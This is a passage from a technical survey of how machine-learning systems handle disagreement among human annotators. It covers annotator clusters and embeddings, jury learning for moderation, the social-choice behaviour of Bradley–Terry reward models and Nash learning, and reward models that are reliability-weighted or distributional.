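Annotators can also be grouped by how they label. *Beyond Majority Voting* describes a method that identifies annotators only by anonymous codes. It computes Cohen's kappa for every pair of annotators on the items they both labelled, then clusters the annotators, usually into three groups, using 1 − kappa as the distance. A majority vote within each cluster gives up to three labels per item, and a model learns one output per cluster. On a sentiment dataset in Nigerian Pidgin, one of the 11 annotators had supplied 7,982 labels and another only 676, so pooling combined the labels of less active annotators with those of others.

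With a shared encoder, predicting the answers of annotator clusters gave a higher F1 than predicting those of individual annotators on 11 of 15 datasets in African languages and English. F1 averaged 64.1 for clusters, 57.2 for individual annotators and 52.7 for a classifier trained on majority votes.

The clusters' lead over majority vote is probably inflated, because the majority-vote classifier seems to have learned nothing on three datasets. Its F1 was 26.5 on Mozambican Portuguese, where 66% of texts are neutral, and a program that always answered "neutral" would score the same. Its scores of 23.5 on Nigerian Pidgin and 47.4 on English hate speech also match those of a program that gives every text the same answer. Without these three datasets, the clusters' average lead falls from 11.4 points to 5.8 over majority vote, and from 6.9 to 2.9 over individual outputs.

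All these tests used the majority vote as the reference label, so the results suggest that clustering predicts the majority well when annotators have labelled unequal amounts. The tests didn't measure how well a cluster's output predicts the labels of its own members. A site's operators would need to know this before using clusters to represent different points of view.

### When people are inconsistent

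An annotator model can only learn habits that people have. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (Yung, Ignatev and colleagues, 2026) tested annotator models on a task where disagreement has little to do with values. Annotators read two neighbouring passages and chose a connective, such as "because" or "whereas", to express how they were related. If the passages say that a man lowers a car window and that heavy rain is falling, one reader may see a contrast (he opened it despite the rain) and another may see two simultaneous events.

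The data had ten labels per item from a pool of 164 crowd workers, who had given about 450 labels each. The researchers built all their models on the same language model and trained each one twice, once with five broad classes and once with 17 finer ones. One model learned the distribution of answers without using the annotators' identities. The others used Davani and colleagues' separate outputs for each annotator and Deng and colleagues' annotator embeddings.

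| Test | Distribution model | Separate outputs | Annotator embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on individual labels, 5 classes | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on individual labels, 17 classes | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Distance from the annotators' distribution, 5 classes (lower is better) | 0.118 | – | 0.123 |
| Distance from the annotators' distribution, 17 classes (lower is better) | 0.269 | – | 0.450 |

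Embeddings were the best way to predict individuals' answers with both five and 17 classes, though they were far less accurate with 17. For predicting the distribution of answers, the annotator model and the distribution model were about equal with five classes, each doing better on two of the four distance measures. With 17 classes, the distribution model was clearly better on all four, even though the annotator model had the advantage of averaging its predictions for the ten people who had labelled the item, while the distribution model had no information about who they were.

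Yung and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to workers behaving inconsistently on hard items. The model correctly learned that one worker leaned towards comparisons and another towards causes. It did badly on two workers who often chose "no relation", apparently to avoid deciding when a passage confused them. It is hard to predict from a worker's past labels whether a passage will confuse them on a given day.

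However, ambiguity in the text caused more of the disagreement than difficulty did. The researchers classified 300 labels, three for each of 100 items, and found that 35% matched at least one of the other two labels for the same item. They attributed the others to ambiguity in the text (31%), the mental demands of the task (15%), errors (11%) and the design of the task (8%). Much of the disagreement could therefore reflect stable preferences between reasonable readings, even if having 17 classes made those preferences hard to learn.

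The embedding model was also least accurate for the workers who agreed least with the majority. With 17 classes, its accuracy was 0.25 for them and about 0.45 for everyone else. Some of these workers were probably careless. Still, a site that builds an annotator model to hear from dissenters should check the model's accuracy on them separately, because accurate predictions for people who usually side with the majority can keep the average high.

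### A newcomer with few labels

Suppose Farah joins the site's annotators and has labelled ten comments. What each design can do for Farah depends on what it learns from.

| Design | Data it needs | What it offers a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate outputs | Enough labels from each person to include every answer | Nothing personal until the team trains a new output |
| Annotator embeddings | Labels with annotator codes, often a few dozen per person | A rough vector from the average of the first labels, or a learned one after more training |
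| Demographic attributes | The same survey answers from everyone | An immediate prediction, often no better than one from the text alone |
| Clusters | Items that pairs of annotators both labelled | The answers of the closest cluster, after enough shared items |

Embeddings don't help predict how a new annotator will answer. Orlikowski and colleagues report that Deng's team tested its embeddings on unseen annotators and found no improvement over using the text alone. Until Farah has labeled some items, the sensible prediction is the one the site would make for a typical annotator.

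Ten labels are also too few to place Farah in a cluster with any confidence. If Farah and Ana agree on seven of ten comments, and chance agreement is 50%, their kappa is 0.4 with a standard error of about 0.29. Farah could agree with Ana more than any other annotator does, or barely more than chance. The site can learn faster by choosing comments on which its existing clusters disagree, since a comment that everyone calls toxic doesn't help identify whose standard Farah shares.

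With so little data, a flexible model will also mistake chance patterns in an annotator's labels for habits, so partial pooling is useful here too. Long histories may not be necessary, though, since in Yung and colleagues' data the embedding model predicted workers equally well whether they had an average of 93 training labels or 540. Data is also scarce when a system has to hand cases to an expert who is new to it.

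### Jury learning

Even when a model can predict how each annotator would answer, someone has to decide whose predicted answers count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes that an explicit choice. A site using the system specifies a jury, either by its makeup, such as six women and six men, or by naming particular annotators. For each new comment, the system fills the seats with matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would rate the comment and averages the ratings. It does this 100 times with different annotators and takes the median of the 100 averages as the verdict. The site can also vary the jury with the subject, for example by reserving more seats for women when a comment is about women.

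Here is an invented case. Annotators rate toxicity from 0 to 4, and the site removes a comment if the jury's average is at least 1. For "You people never learn", the model predicts an average rating of 1.6 among annotators from the ethnic group that the comment may be about, and 0.6 among everyone else. A jury with three seats for the first group and nine for the rest gives

(3 × 1.6 + 9 × 0.6)/12 = 0.85,

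so the comment stays up. With six seats each, the average is 1.1 and the comment comes down. The smallest change that reverses the first verdict is to move two seats, which gives (5 × 1.6 + 7 × 0.6)/12 = 1.02. Gordon and colleagues' system can search for this "counterfactual jury" automatically, so a moderator can see how much a decision depends on the choice of jurors.

Jurors from the same group differ, so the verdict also depends on which jurors are drawn. If predicted ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 0.8, the average of 12 jurors has a standard deviation of about 0.23. The original jury would then call the comment toxic in roughly 26% of draws, the jury with five seats in 53%, and the evenly split jury in 67%. A "toxic" verdict from the jury with five seats is close to a coin toss, so the site should show the percentage along with the verdict.

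The researchers trained their model on 107,620 comments rated by 17,280 people, most of whom had rated only about 20. On new comments, a standard classifier's prediction was off by an average of 0.90 points from each person's rating. Adding group attributes cut the error to 0.81, and adding each person's identity as well cut it to 0.61. Most of the improvement thus came from knowing the individual. For Black annotators, the full model reduced the error from 1.12 to 0.65. (The researchers didn't test identity without group attributes, so this doesn't contradict the finding that groups add nothing to individual labels.)

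They then asked moderators from Discord, Reddit and similar communities to choose 12-person juries. The share of non-White jurors in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times the share of non-White annotators in the original dataset, and these juries changed an average of 13.6% of decisions. Decisions on contested comments were more likely to change. Two random annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time on comments whose decision changed and 37.2% of the time on the others.

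The 13.6% figure probably overstates the effect of the moderators' choices, because the jury system was compared with the standard classifier, which uses a different model. The change of model would have altered some decisions even with a jury that mirrored the dataset. Running the same annotator model with the moderators' juries and with a jury that mirrors the dataset would isolate the effect of jury composition.

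Assigning jury seats by group also raises the worry about stereotypes. Gordon and colleagues respond by modelling individuals and showing where each juror falls in the range of their group, so that nobody mistakes one juror's view for the group's. This helps the person reading the screen but has little effect on the verdict, because the median of many random juries lies close to the average of the group means, weighted by seats. A group that is evenly split and a group of moderates can therefore produce nearly the same verdict, though the split group makes the verdict less certain. Site operators who care about a particular minority within a group would have to give that minority its own seats.

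### Predictions are not participation

An annotator who rated 20 comments for a small fee may have their votes predicted on millions of others. They never saw those comments, and they can't explain the predicted votes or change their mind. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that their system also leaves out deliberation, in which real jurors hear one another's reasons before they decide. The predictions have an average error of 0.61 on a five-point scale, so many of them won't match the votes the annotator would have cast.

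The researchers' replies mostly concern accountability. They want organisations to publish the composition of their juries and let people try out alternatives. They also suggest letting stakeholders challenge the exclusion of jurors, as lawyers can in American courts. They warn that a company could use a simulated jury to avoid blame, and insist that the company remains responsible for the result. In their example of good practice, community members help choose the jury and test it privately, and the site uses the jury's verdicts to decide which comments human moderators should review first.

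Privacy is harder to reconcile with accuracy. A model of one person's reactions to hate speech can reveal beliefs they would rather keep private, especially if the pool of annotators is small. Davani and colleagues recommend that datasets include individual labels only if they are anonymised and shared with appropriate consent. Gordon and colleagues add that annotators should know in advance that someone might recover their attributes from the data. Gupta and colleagues' model uses only group membership, so it avoids individual records but treats everyone in a group alike.

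None of these measures gives the absent annotator a say in a particular case. If the site wants to claim that a community took part in a decision, it has to ask members of that community. The model can still pick out the comments where those members' answers are most likely to change the outcome.

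## What a single reward learned from disagreeing people represents

Developers who train a chatbot on human comparisons usually pool them and fit one reward model, which gives a response the same score no matter who reads it. When annotators disagree, no single set of scores can match all their preferences. The scores still follow a definite rule, which voting theorists have studied since the eighteenth century.

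Suppose someone asks an assistant whether to lend money to a brother. Answer A is a blunt "no", answer B is a "no" with caveats, and answer C is only caveats. Sixty percent of annotators rank A first, B second and C third. The other 40% dislike bluntness and rank B first, C second and A third. So 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Written as a probability, the Bradley–Terry assumption from the first section is that the chance of a person preferring response y to response z is

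P(y ≻ z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r(y) is the reward of y and σ is the logistic function.

Equal rewards mean even chances, a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Only the differences matter, so we can set any one reward to zero. Training looks for the rewards that minimise

L = −Σ ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

summed over all the comparisons.

The model assumes that one set of rewards describes everybody and that people depart from it only by chance, so it can't distinguish two opposed camps from an undecided population. In the example, no rewards fit the data. A beats B and C equally often, which would require B and C to have the same reward, yet everyone prefers B to C.

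### Why the fit follows Borda scores

To see what the fit does instead, assume that there are unlimited comparisons, that every pair appears equally often and that training can set each response's reward freely. If P(y ≻ z) is now the actual share of annotators who prefer y to z, the derivative of the loss with respect to r(y) is proportional to

Σ_z [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)],

where z runs over the other responses. At the minimum this is zero for every y, so

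Σ_z σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ_z P(y ≻ z).

The fit therefore has to match each response's total win rate, but not its win rate against any particular rival. Dividing the right-hand side by the number of rivals gives the response's Borda score, which is its chance of being preferred to a randomly drawn rival.

Rewards and Borda scores also rank the responses in the same order. If we add ½ to both sides, for an imaginary comparison of y with itself, the left-hand side becomes the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score has a higher reward. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this for RLHF with annotators who differ. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, traces the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring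 tournaments.

In the example, the Borda scores are (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6 for A, (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7 for B and (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2 for C. The fitted rewards are about −0.31 for A, 0 for B and −1.55 for C.

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts that most people prefer B to A, but most actually prefer A. The errors cancel in each response's average, since 42% and 78% average to A's true average of 60%. More data won't help, because the model is already the best fit to unlimited data.

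Real reward models can't set each reward freely, because the same parameters score every response. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that when rewards are a weighted sum of fixed features, a model trained with a loss from a broad family that includes the Bradley–Terry loss can rank a response below one that every annotator likes less. The weights have to fit all the comparisons at once, so training may get a unanimous pair wrong to fit others that affect the loss more. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the two responses in the proof have almost identical features, so ranking them wrongly adds very little to the loss. Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended the result to richer kinds of reward model. These are constructed cases, and they don't show how often such misrankings happen in practice.

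### Majority labels change the winner

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model, according to Halpern and colleagues. In the example, this turns both 60% shares into 100%. A response's Borda score is then the share of rivals it beats by majority, so A now comes first with a score of 1, followed by B with 0.5 and C with 0.

Copeland's rule ranks candidates by their number of pairwise majority wins. A is also the Condorcet winner, which *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) defines as an alternative that beats every other in a pairwise majority vote. Copeland's rule always puts a Condorcet winner first, but Borda's rule may not.

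A now wins every comparison, so raising its reward always lowers the loss, and no finite set of rewards minimizes it. Siththaranjan and colleagues handle such cases by adding a small penalty on large rewards, (λ/2) Σ r(y)², which makes the solution unique without changing the order of the rewards.

A vote among a few people has an intermediate effect. If three random annotators vote on each pair, A wins the vote against each rival 65% of the time. B still leads, with a Borda score of 0.68 to A's 0.65. With five annotators, A wins 68% of the time and leads by 0.68 to 0.66, so two extra labels per comparison can reverse the ranking without any change in people's opinions.

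Earlier sections treated majority vote as a way to estimate a correct answer. If annotators have different preferences, choosing between raw and majority labels means choosing a voting rule. The loss function also affects the voting rule. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) matches different losses to different voting rules so that developers can choose a rule deliberately.

### Which responses and pairs annotators saw

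If we remove C, the reward is fit only to the 60/40 split between A and B, and A's reward is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher than B's. B's earlier lead depended on everyone preferring B to C, even though that doesn't show whether people prefer A or B.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, observed this in a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. They simulated 2,048 comparisons between three colours by a population with the same 60–40 split as in the example, with blue, red and green replacing A, B and C. They fitted a reward model to these comparisons and trained the language model against it. The trained model almost always answered "red". When they removed green from the data and repeated the process, it answered "blue".

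C's share of the candidates matters as well as its presence. Suppose the developer draws both responses in each comparison independently, and C makes up a share c of the draws. If we count a response's meeting with itself as a tie, B's Borda score minus A's is

0.4c − 0.1(1 − c),

so B leads only if c is above 0.2. With one copy of each answer, c is one third. But language models often produce several paraphrases of the same answer. If the candidates are four near-identical versions of A, one B and one C, then c falls to one sixth and A leads. Four versions of B, with one A and one C, would also put A ahead.

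Developers can merge exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to detect. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues, who weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Four paraphrases of A would then share roughly the weight of one. But someone has to decide how to measure the distance between two responses. A polite and a rude refusal might be far apart if the measure is based on wording, but the same if it is based on content.

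The choice of pairs can also change the result. Suppose a team saves money by skipping comparisons whose outcome is obvious, as active learning tends to do, so nobody compares B with C. The rewards can then match the remaining two splits exactly by putting A 0.41 above both B and C. B loses its lead and ties with C, even though everyone prefers B to C. Public leaderboards that rank chatbots with a Bradley–Terry model have the same problem. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) points out that Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two anonymous models, deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

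### Small gaps grow in training

The reward model's scores affect users only through the language model that developers train on them. In the idealised case, where training finds the exact optimum, the trained model gives response y with probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(η r(y)),

where π₀ is the starting model's probability and η sets how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the starting model. If the starting model gives A, B and C equally often, η = 1 produces B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%. At η = 10, B's share is about 95% and A's about 5%. A lead of 0.31 that was itself an artefact of C's presence has become a nearly fixed answer.

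The same happens when no option leads. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also simulated three equal groups whose preferences formed a cycle, so that a majority preferred the first colour to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. All three Borda scores were equal, but the language model trained on the reward settled on green every time. Chance in the data or training presumably gave green a tiny advantage, which optimisation magnified. Stopping training early or using a smaller η would reduce the effect but also leave the model closer to its starting point, which may have its own biases.

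### Broad acceptance or blandness

Some would argue that B should win, because everyone ranks it first or second, whereas 40% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda's rule favours compromises that no group strongly opposes over responses that a narrow majority supports. Favouring such compromises is reasonable for an assistant that must give everyone the same answer.

Critics reply that a rule that rewards broad acceptability tends to favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes Borda as "smoothing over sharp disagreement". Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue on democratic grounds that a model should instead give the answer most people rank first.

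I would not judge whether B is a good compromise from rankings alone, because that depends on how much people like B. Choosing B would hurt the majority, who prefer A, only a little if they find B nearly as good, but a lot if they find it useless, and the rankings are the same in both cases.

Borda's rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If just over a third of those who prefer A claimed to prefer C to B, B's win rate against C would fall from 100% to below 80%, its Borda score would drop below 0.6, and A would win. Annotators would have to know which responses are competing and either coordinate or think alike, which is more plausible among activists rating a public chatbot than among paid contractors.

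### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Another approach uses pairwise preferences directly instead of a single score. The margin by which people prefer y to z is M(y, z) = P(y ≻ z) − P(z ≻ y). A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that satisfies the following condition against any other distribution: when we draw one response from each, the average margin in favor of the lottery's response is never negative.

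If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery gives it all the probability, so in the example it always picks A. Removing C or adding exact copies changes nothing. In the three-way cycle, the lottery gives each colour a third. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards such a lottery by comparing its responses with those from versions of itself, using a preference model that predicts which response people would prefer. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma with this kind of method, it answered "blue" with or without green in the data, and gave each colour about a third of the time in the cycle.

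Halpern and colleagues point out that near-duplicates can still shift the method's lottery, however close they are. And when a majority has a favourite, the method may never choose the minority's favourite. In the example, the 40% who rank A last would get A every time.

Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, examine what this means when a user can ask for several responses and pick the best. They prove that extra samples from a Nash-trained model may add almost nothing, because the samples can all be the same. If the assistant instead gave A and B equally often, a set of four samples would include a given person's favourite 94% of the time. With one sample, it would give people their favourite only 50% of the time, compared with 60% for always answering A.

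Cai and Zheng propose a game with k + 1 players, in which each player's response competes against the best of the other k. At a symmetric equilibrium, where all players use the same model, a set of k samples from that model matches or beats any single response at least k/(k + 1) of the time, which is 67% for two samples and 80% for four. No method can guarantee a better rate in general. The guarantee assumes that users reliably pick the response they prefer, and there is no general proof that self-play converges to the equilibrium with more than two players.

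### How much average utility is lost

Many developers would say they want to maximise average utility, meaning how much people value the response on average. Comparisons don't record how much an annotator values each response. Suppose the 60% value A at 1 and B at 0.9, and the 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. The averages are 0.6 for A and 0.94 for B. Now suppose the 60% value A at 1 and B at 0.1, and the 40% value A at 0.1 and B at 0.3. The averages are 0.64 for A and 0.18 for B. If annotators always choose the response they value more, both populations give the same answers.

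Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. If leaving it out raises each high-income user's utility by 1 unit and lowers each low-income user's by 10, and 80% of users have high incomes, average utility falls by 1.2. But giving weight to strong preferences could let a small group with extreme views dominate.

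Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted rewards rank responses by average utility if individual departures from that average are independent between responses and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each response. Ordinary noise may meet these conditions, but disagreement between two camps with opposed tastes doesn't.

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss with a quantity called distortion. For a given population,

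distortion = (best achievable average utility)/(average utility obtained),

and a method's distortion is its worst value over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means that the method may obtain only half of what was possible. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that comparisons are unlimited, and that each annotator follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, preferring y to z with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))). The number β sets how consistently people choose what they value more. If someone would pick the worst possible response over the best 1% of the time, β is about 4.6.

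Even then, some loss is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose 19% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the other 81% value the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.1. With β = 4.6, the first group picks the special response 99% of the time and the second picks it 39% of the time, so it wins about half its comparisons, as every other response does. The data therefore can't be used to identify the special response, even though its average utility is 0.19 and each of the others averages about 0.08.

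Working out the worst case gives a lower limit on the distortion of any method that uses one comparison per person:

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is 2.34 when β is 4.6. Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning achieves this limit and that reward-based training doesn't.

| Setting | Reward-based training | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on how far training moves the model, candidates drawn independently | More than D, at most D² (2.34 and 5.5 when β = 4.6) | D |
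| Limit on how far training moves the model | Can grow exponentially with β | D |
| Limit on movement, and the two candidates in a pair not drawn independently | No upper limit | D |

The Nash result has a short proof. For utilities between 0 and 1, a straight-line bound on σ shows that the Nash model's win rate against the best possible model is at most ½ + β(U/4 − ℓU*), where U is the Nash model's average utility, U* is the best model's, and ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β. The Nash model wins at least half the time by construction, so U*/U is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D.

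Reward-based training can do much worse when the comparisons mostly involve a response that the trained model can rarely give. Suppose annotators nearly always compare Y and Z with a popular response X, and rarely with each other. A tiny minority loves Y, and most people mildly like Z. The minority's votes can make Y beat X slightly more often than Z does, so Y gets a higher reward than Z despite its far lower average utility. This would be harmless if the model could answer X. But if the starting model almost never gives X, and the limit on how far training can move the model keeps X rare, training puts nearly all the probability on Y.

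These are worst cases, so they don't show that a typical reward-trained chatbot loses half the available utility. The exponential result also relies on candidates coming from a very different distribution than the starting model's responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the two distributions match, which is closer to common practice.

Collecting more data from each annotator can help. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary. A team can then maximise average utility or a measure that gives more weight to the people who fare worst. This only works if the team records which comparisons came from the same person.

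Knowing which groups a user belongs to can also help. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) points out that Nash learning's good average for the whole population doesn't guarantee a good result for any group within it. The paper's method trains one model that responds differently depending on the user's groups, and extends the limit D to every group on a list chosen in advance, even if the groups overlap. If almost everyone in a group shares a favourite response that the model is free to give, the group's distortion approaches 1.

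In a test that used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, the method's distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The gain depends on groups that predict preferences. If group membership does not predict preferences at all, D remains the best possible guarantee. The evidence on demographic attributes in the previous section suggests that broad categories may predict little.

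### When several answers are acceptable

Comparisons also don't record whether the losing response was good enough. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge AI responses to questions about local life and politics. Each of the 107 prompts had three responses and was shown to three participants, who could mark any number of the responses as acceptable. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each approved by two or more participants. Choosing a single winner would discard the other approved responses. Their example is Malaysia's independence, which people may date to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

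The 79% figure mostly reflects how often participants said yes. They accepted 65% of all responses, and if each acceptance had been independent with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. So the figure shows that several answers are often acceptable, but not that the approvals follow distinct cultural perspectives. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of cultural differences. For example, two of three accepted a reading of a village proverb as a gentle invitation to join in local culture, although another response had unanimous approval. With three judges per prompt, the results are also sensitive to the approval threshold, and only 23 prompts had more than one response that all three accepted.

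A reward model, which Chua and colleagues didn't train, scores every response, so it wouldn't necessarily discard the runners-up. Two equally popular answers can get equal rewards, and a model trained on those rewards can keep giving both if developers don't optimise it too hard. The more basic problem is that comparisons alone can't distinguish two good answers from two bad ones, since annotators may split evenly over either pair. A team that wants its model to keep several good answers and avoid bad ones has to ask annotators separately whether each answer is acceptable.

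## Reward models that keep track of disagreement

Suppose five annotators compare the blunt "no" (answer A) with the "no" that comes with caveats (answer B), and three prefer A. If the two dissenters made mistakes, the developer needs to know how reliable each annotator is. If the votes are a sample from a range of opinion, the reward model should predict that range. If the annotators belong to two camps with settled tastes, each camp needs its own reward. Researchers have built reward models on each of these assumptions.

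### Weighting comparisons by reliability

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid and Skene's model to preferences. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), assumes that each comparison has one true outcome: A is better, B is better, or they tie. Expectation–maximisation estimates that outcome for every pair, along with a three-by-three confusion matrix for every annotator. An annotator's reliability score is the average of the matrix's three diagonal entries, so someone whose answers are independent of the true outcome scores one third.

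RGPO drops the pairs it infers to be ties and weights the rest by how well reliable annotators agree. Let P be the share of votes for A, with each vote counted in proportion to the annotator's reliability and tie votes left out. The entropy of the vote,

H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P),

is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. The pair's weight is

w = ½[1 + tanh((1 − H)/λ)].

With the default λ = 1, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88. If all annotators are equally reliable, a 4–1 vote gets 0.64 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51. The weight never falls below 0.5, so an evenly split pair still counts more than half as much as a unanimous one.

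Huang and colleagues use these weights in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but defines the reward of response y as

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the trained and starting models give to y, and β is a constant. RGPO multiplies each pair's loss by w.

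The researchers tested RGPO on MultiPref (10,461 comparisons with four labels each, from a pool of ordinary and expert annotators) and HelpSteer2 (11,824 comparisons). The scores below are for the language model Llama 3 8B. Each is the percentage of prompts on which an automatic judge preferred the model's answer to one from a version of GPT-4. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are adjusted for answer length.

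| Training | MultiPref, AlpacaEval 2 | MultiPref, Arena-Hard | HelpSteer2, AlpacaEval 2 | HelpSteer2, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 36.9 | 30.3 | 36.9 |
| DPO | 35.6 | 43.7 | 28.8 | 35.0 |
| DPO with RGPO | 38.3 | 46.6 | 31.8 | 36.7 |

Training with RGPO did better than the same training without it in 32 of 36 comparisons, 15 of them statistically significant. The comparisons covered both datasets, two language models, three training methods and three scores. The largest gains came with SimPO, a variant of DPO that was unstable on HelpSteer2. On that dataset, RGPO often only kept training from making the model worse. For example, ordinary DPO left Llama worse than before training, while DPO with RGPO left it roughly where it started.

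Most of the benefit came from the inferred outcomes rather than the weights. On MultiPref, training with only the inferred outcomes scored 37.5 on AlpacaEval 2 and 45.4 on Arena-Hard, while training with only the weights scored 35.8 and 42.5, about the same as ordinary DPO. RGPO also classified far more pairs as ties than simple averaging did (29% instead of 12% on MultiPref), so it trained on about a fifth fewer pairs. Its advantage may therefore come largely from leaving out pairs that closely divided annotators, which a team could do by counting votes. Huang and colleagues compared RGPO with a filter based on annotators' stated confidence, but that filter removed only 4% of individual labels. A better control would drop as many pairs as RGPO does, starting with the closest votes.

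The reliability scores are also imprecise for some annotators. Most MultiPref scores lay between 0.5 and 0.8, and Huang and colleagues attribute those below 0.4 mainly to annotators who had labelled very few pairs. If someone has labelled twelve pairs, four for each true outcome, changing one answer moves their score by 0.08. Partial pooling would make these estimates more stable. On HelpSteer2, the scores may not describe individual people, because the dataset has no annotator identities. The researchers instead treated each label's position in the list as an annotator. The scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, and use of the rating scale did differ between positions, but many people may have contributed to each one.

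### Predicting a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but that the reward model can't see, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they followed. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of rewards instead of one number. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and the chance that a person prefers y to z is

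P(y ≻ z) = Φ((μ_y − μ_z)/√(σ_y² + σ_z²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. In the other version, the model assigns probabilities to a fixed list of evenly spaced rewards. P(y ≻ z) is then the total probability of the combinations in which y's reward is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. Training minimises −ln P for the observed choices. The spread stands for disagreement rather than a shortage of data, so it doesn't vanish as data accumulates.

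The researchers first tested this on made-up options, each labelled with a number a from 0 to 1. Everyone valued options below 0.8 at a. Options at 0.8 or above were worth 2a half the time and nothing the other half, so their average value was still a. An ordinary reward model ranks options by Borda score, which places option 0.9 level with option 0.4. The distributional models gave wide distributions to the options above 0.8, so a developer could see where hidden context mattered.

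The researchers then used a dataset in which annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward model was given no information about which standard applied to which comparison. They tested whether it scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards, and how often its scores matched annotators' judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

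| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, ranked by 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of rewards, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
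| List of rewards, ranked by 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution did not help on its own. When responses were ranked by mean reward, both versions chose the harmful answer more often than the ordinary model did. The improvement came from ranking responses by the reward they exceed with 99% probability, which is μ − 2.33σ in the first version. A harmful but useful answer scores well for helpfulness and terribly for harmlessness, so the reward it exceeds with 99% probability is very low. The same rule would also penalize harmless answers that some people love and others hate.

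The models also detected that the data mixed two standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated the share of variation in reward that comes from the responses rather than from hidden context. For the mean-and-deviation version, it was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined. Detecting two conflicting instructions may be easier, however, than detecting differences between people.

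Both versions draw the rewards of the two responses independently, which is unrealistic when one person judges both. Suppose people differ in how much they like caveats, with a standard deviation of 1, but everyone likes answer B more than answer C by 0.1. Everyone will then choose B, but a model with independent draws predicts that only Φ(0.1/√2), or 53%, will. To match the data, the model has to shrink its deviations, so it may predict a small deviation even when people disagree strongly about both responses.

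### Two thresholds to fix the scale

A model that predicts a mean and a deviation for each response is called a Gaussian reward model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that comparisons can't determine its scale. If we multiply every mean and every deviation by a positive constant c, the input to Φ becomes

(cμ_y − cμ_z)/√(c²σ_y² + c²σ_z²) = (μ_y − μ_z)/√(σ_y² + σ_z²),

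because c cancels. Means of 1 and 0 with deviations of 1 predict that 76% of people prefer the first response, and so do means of 10 and 0 with deviations of 10.

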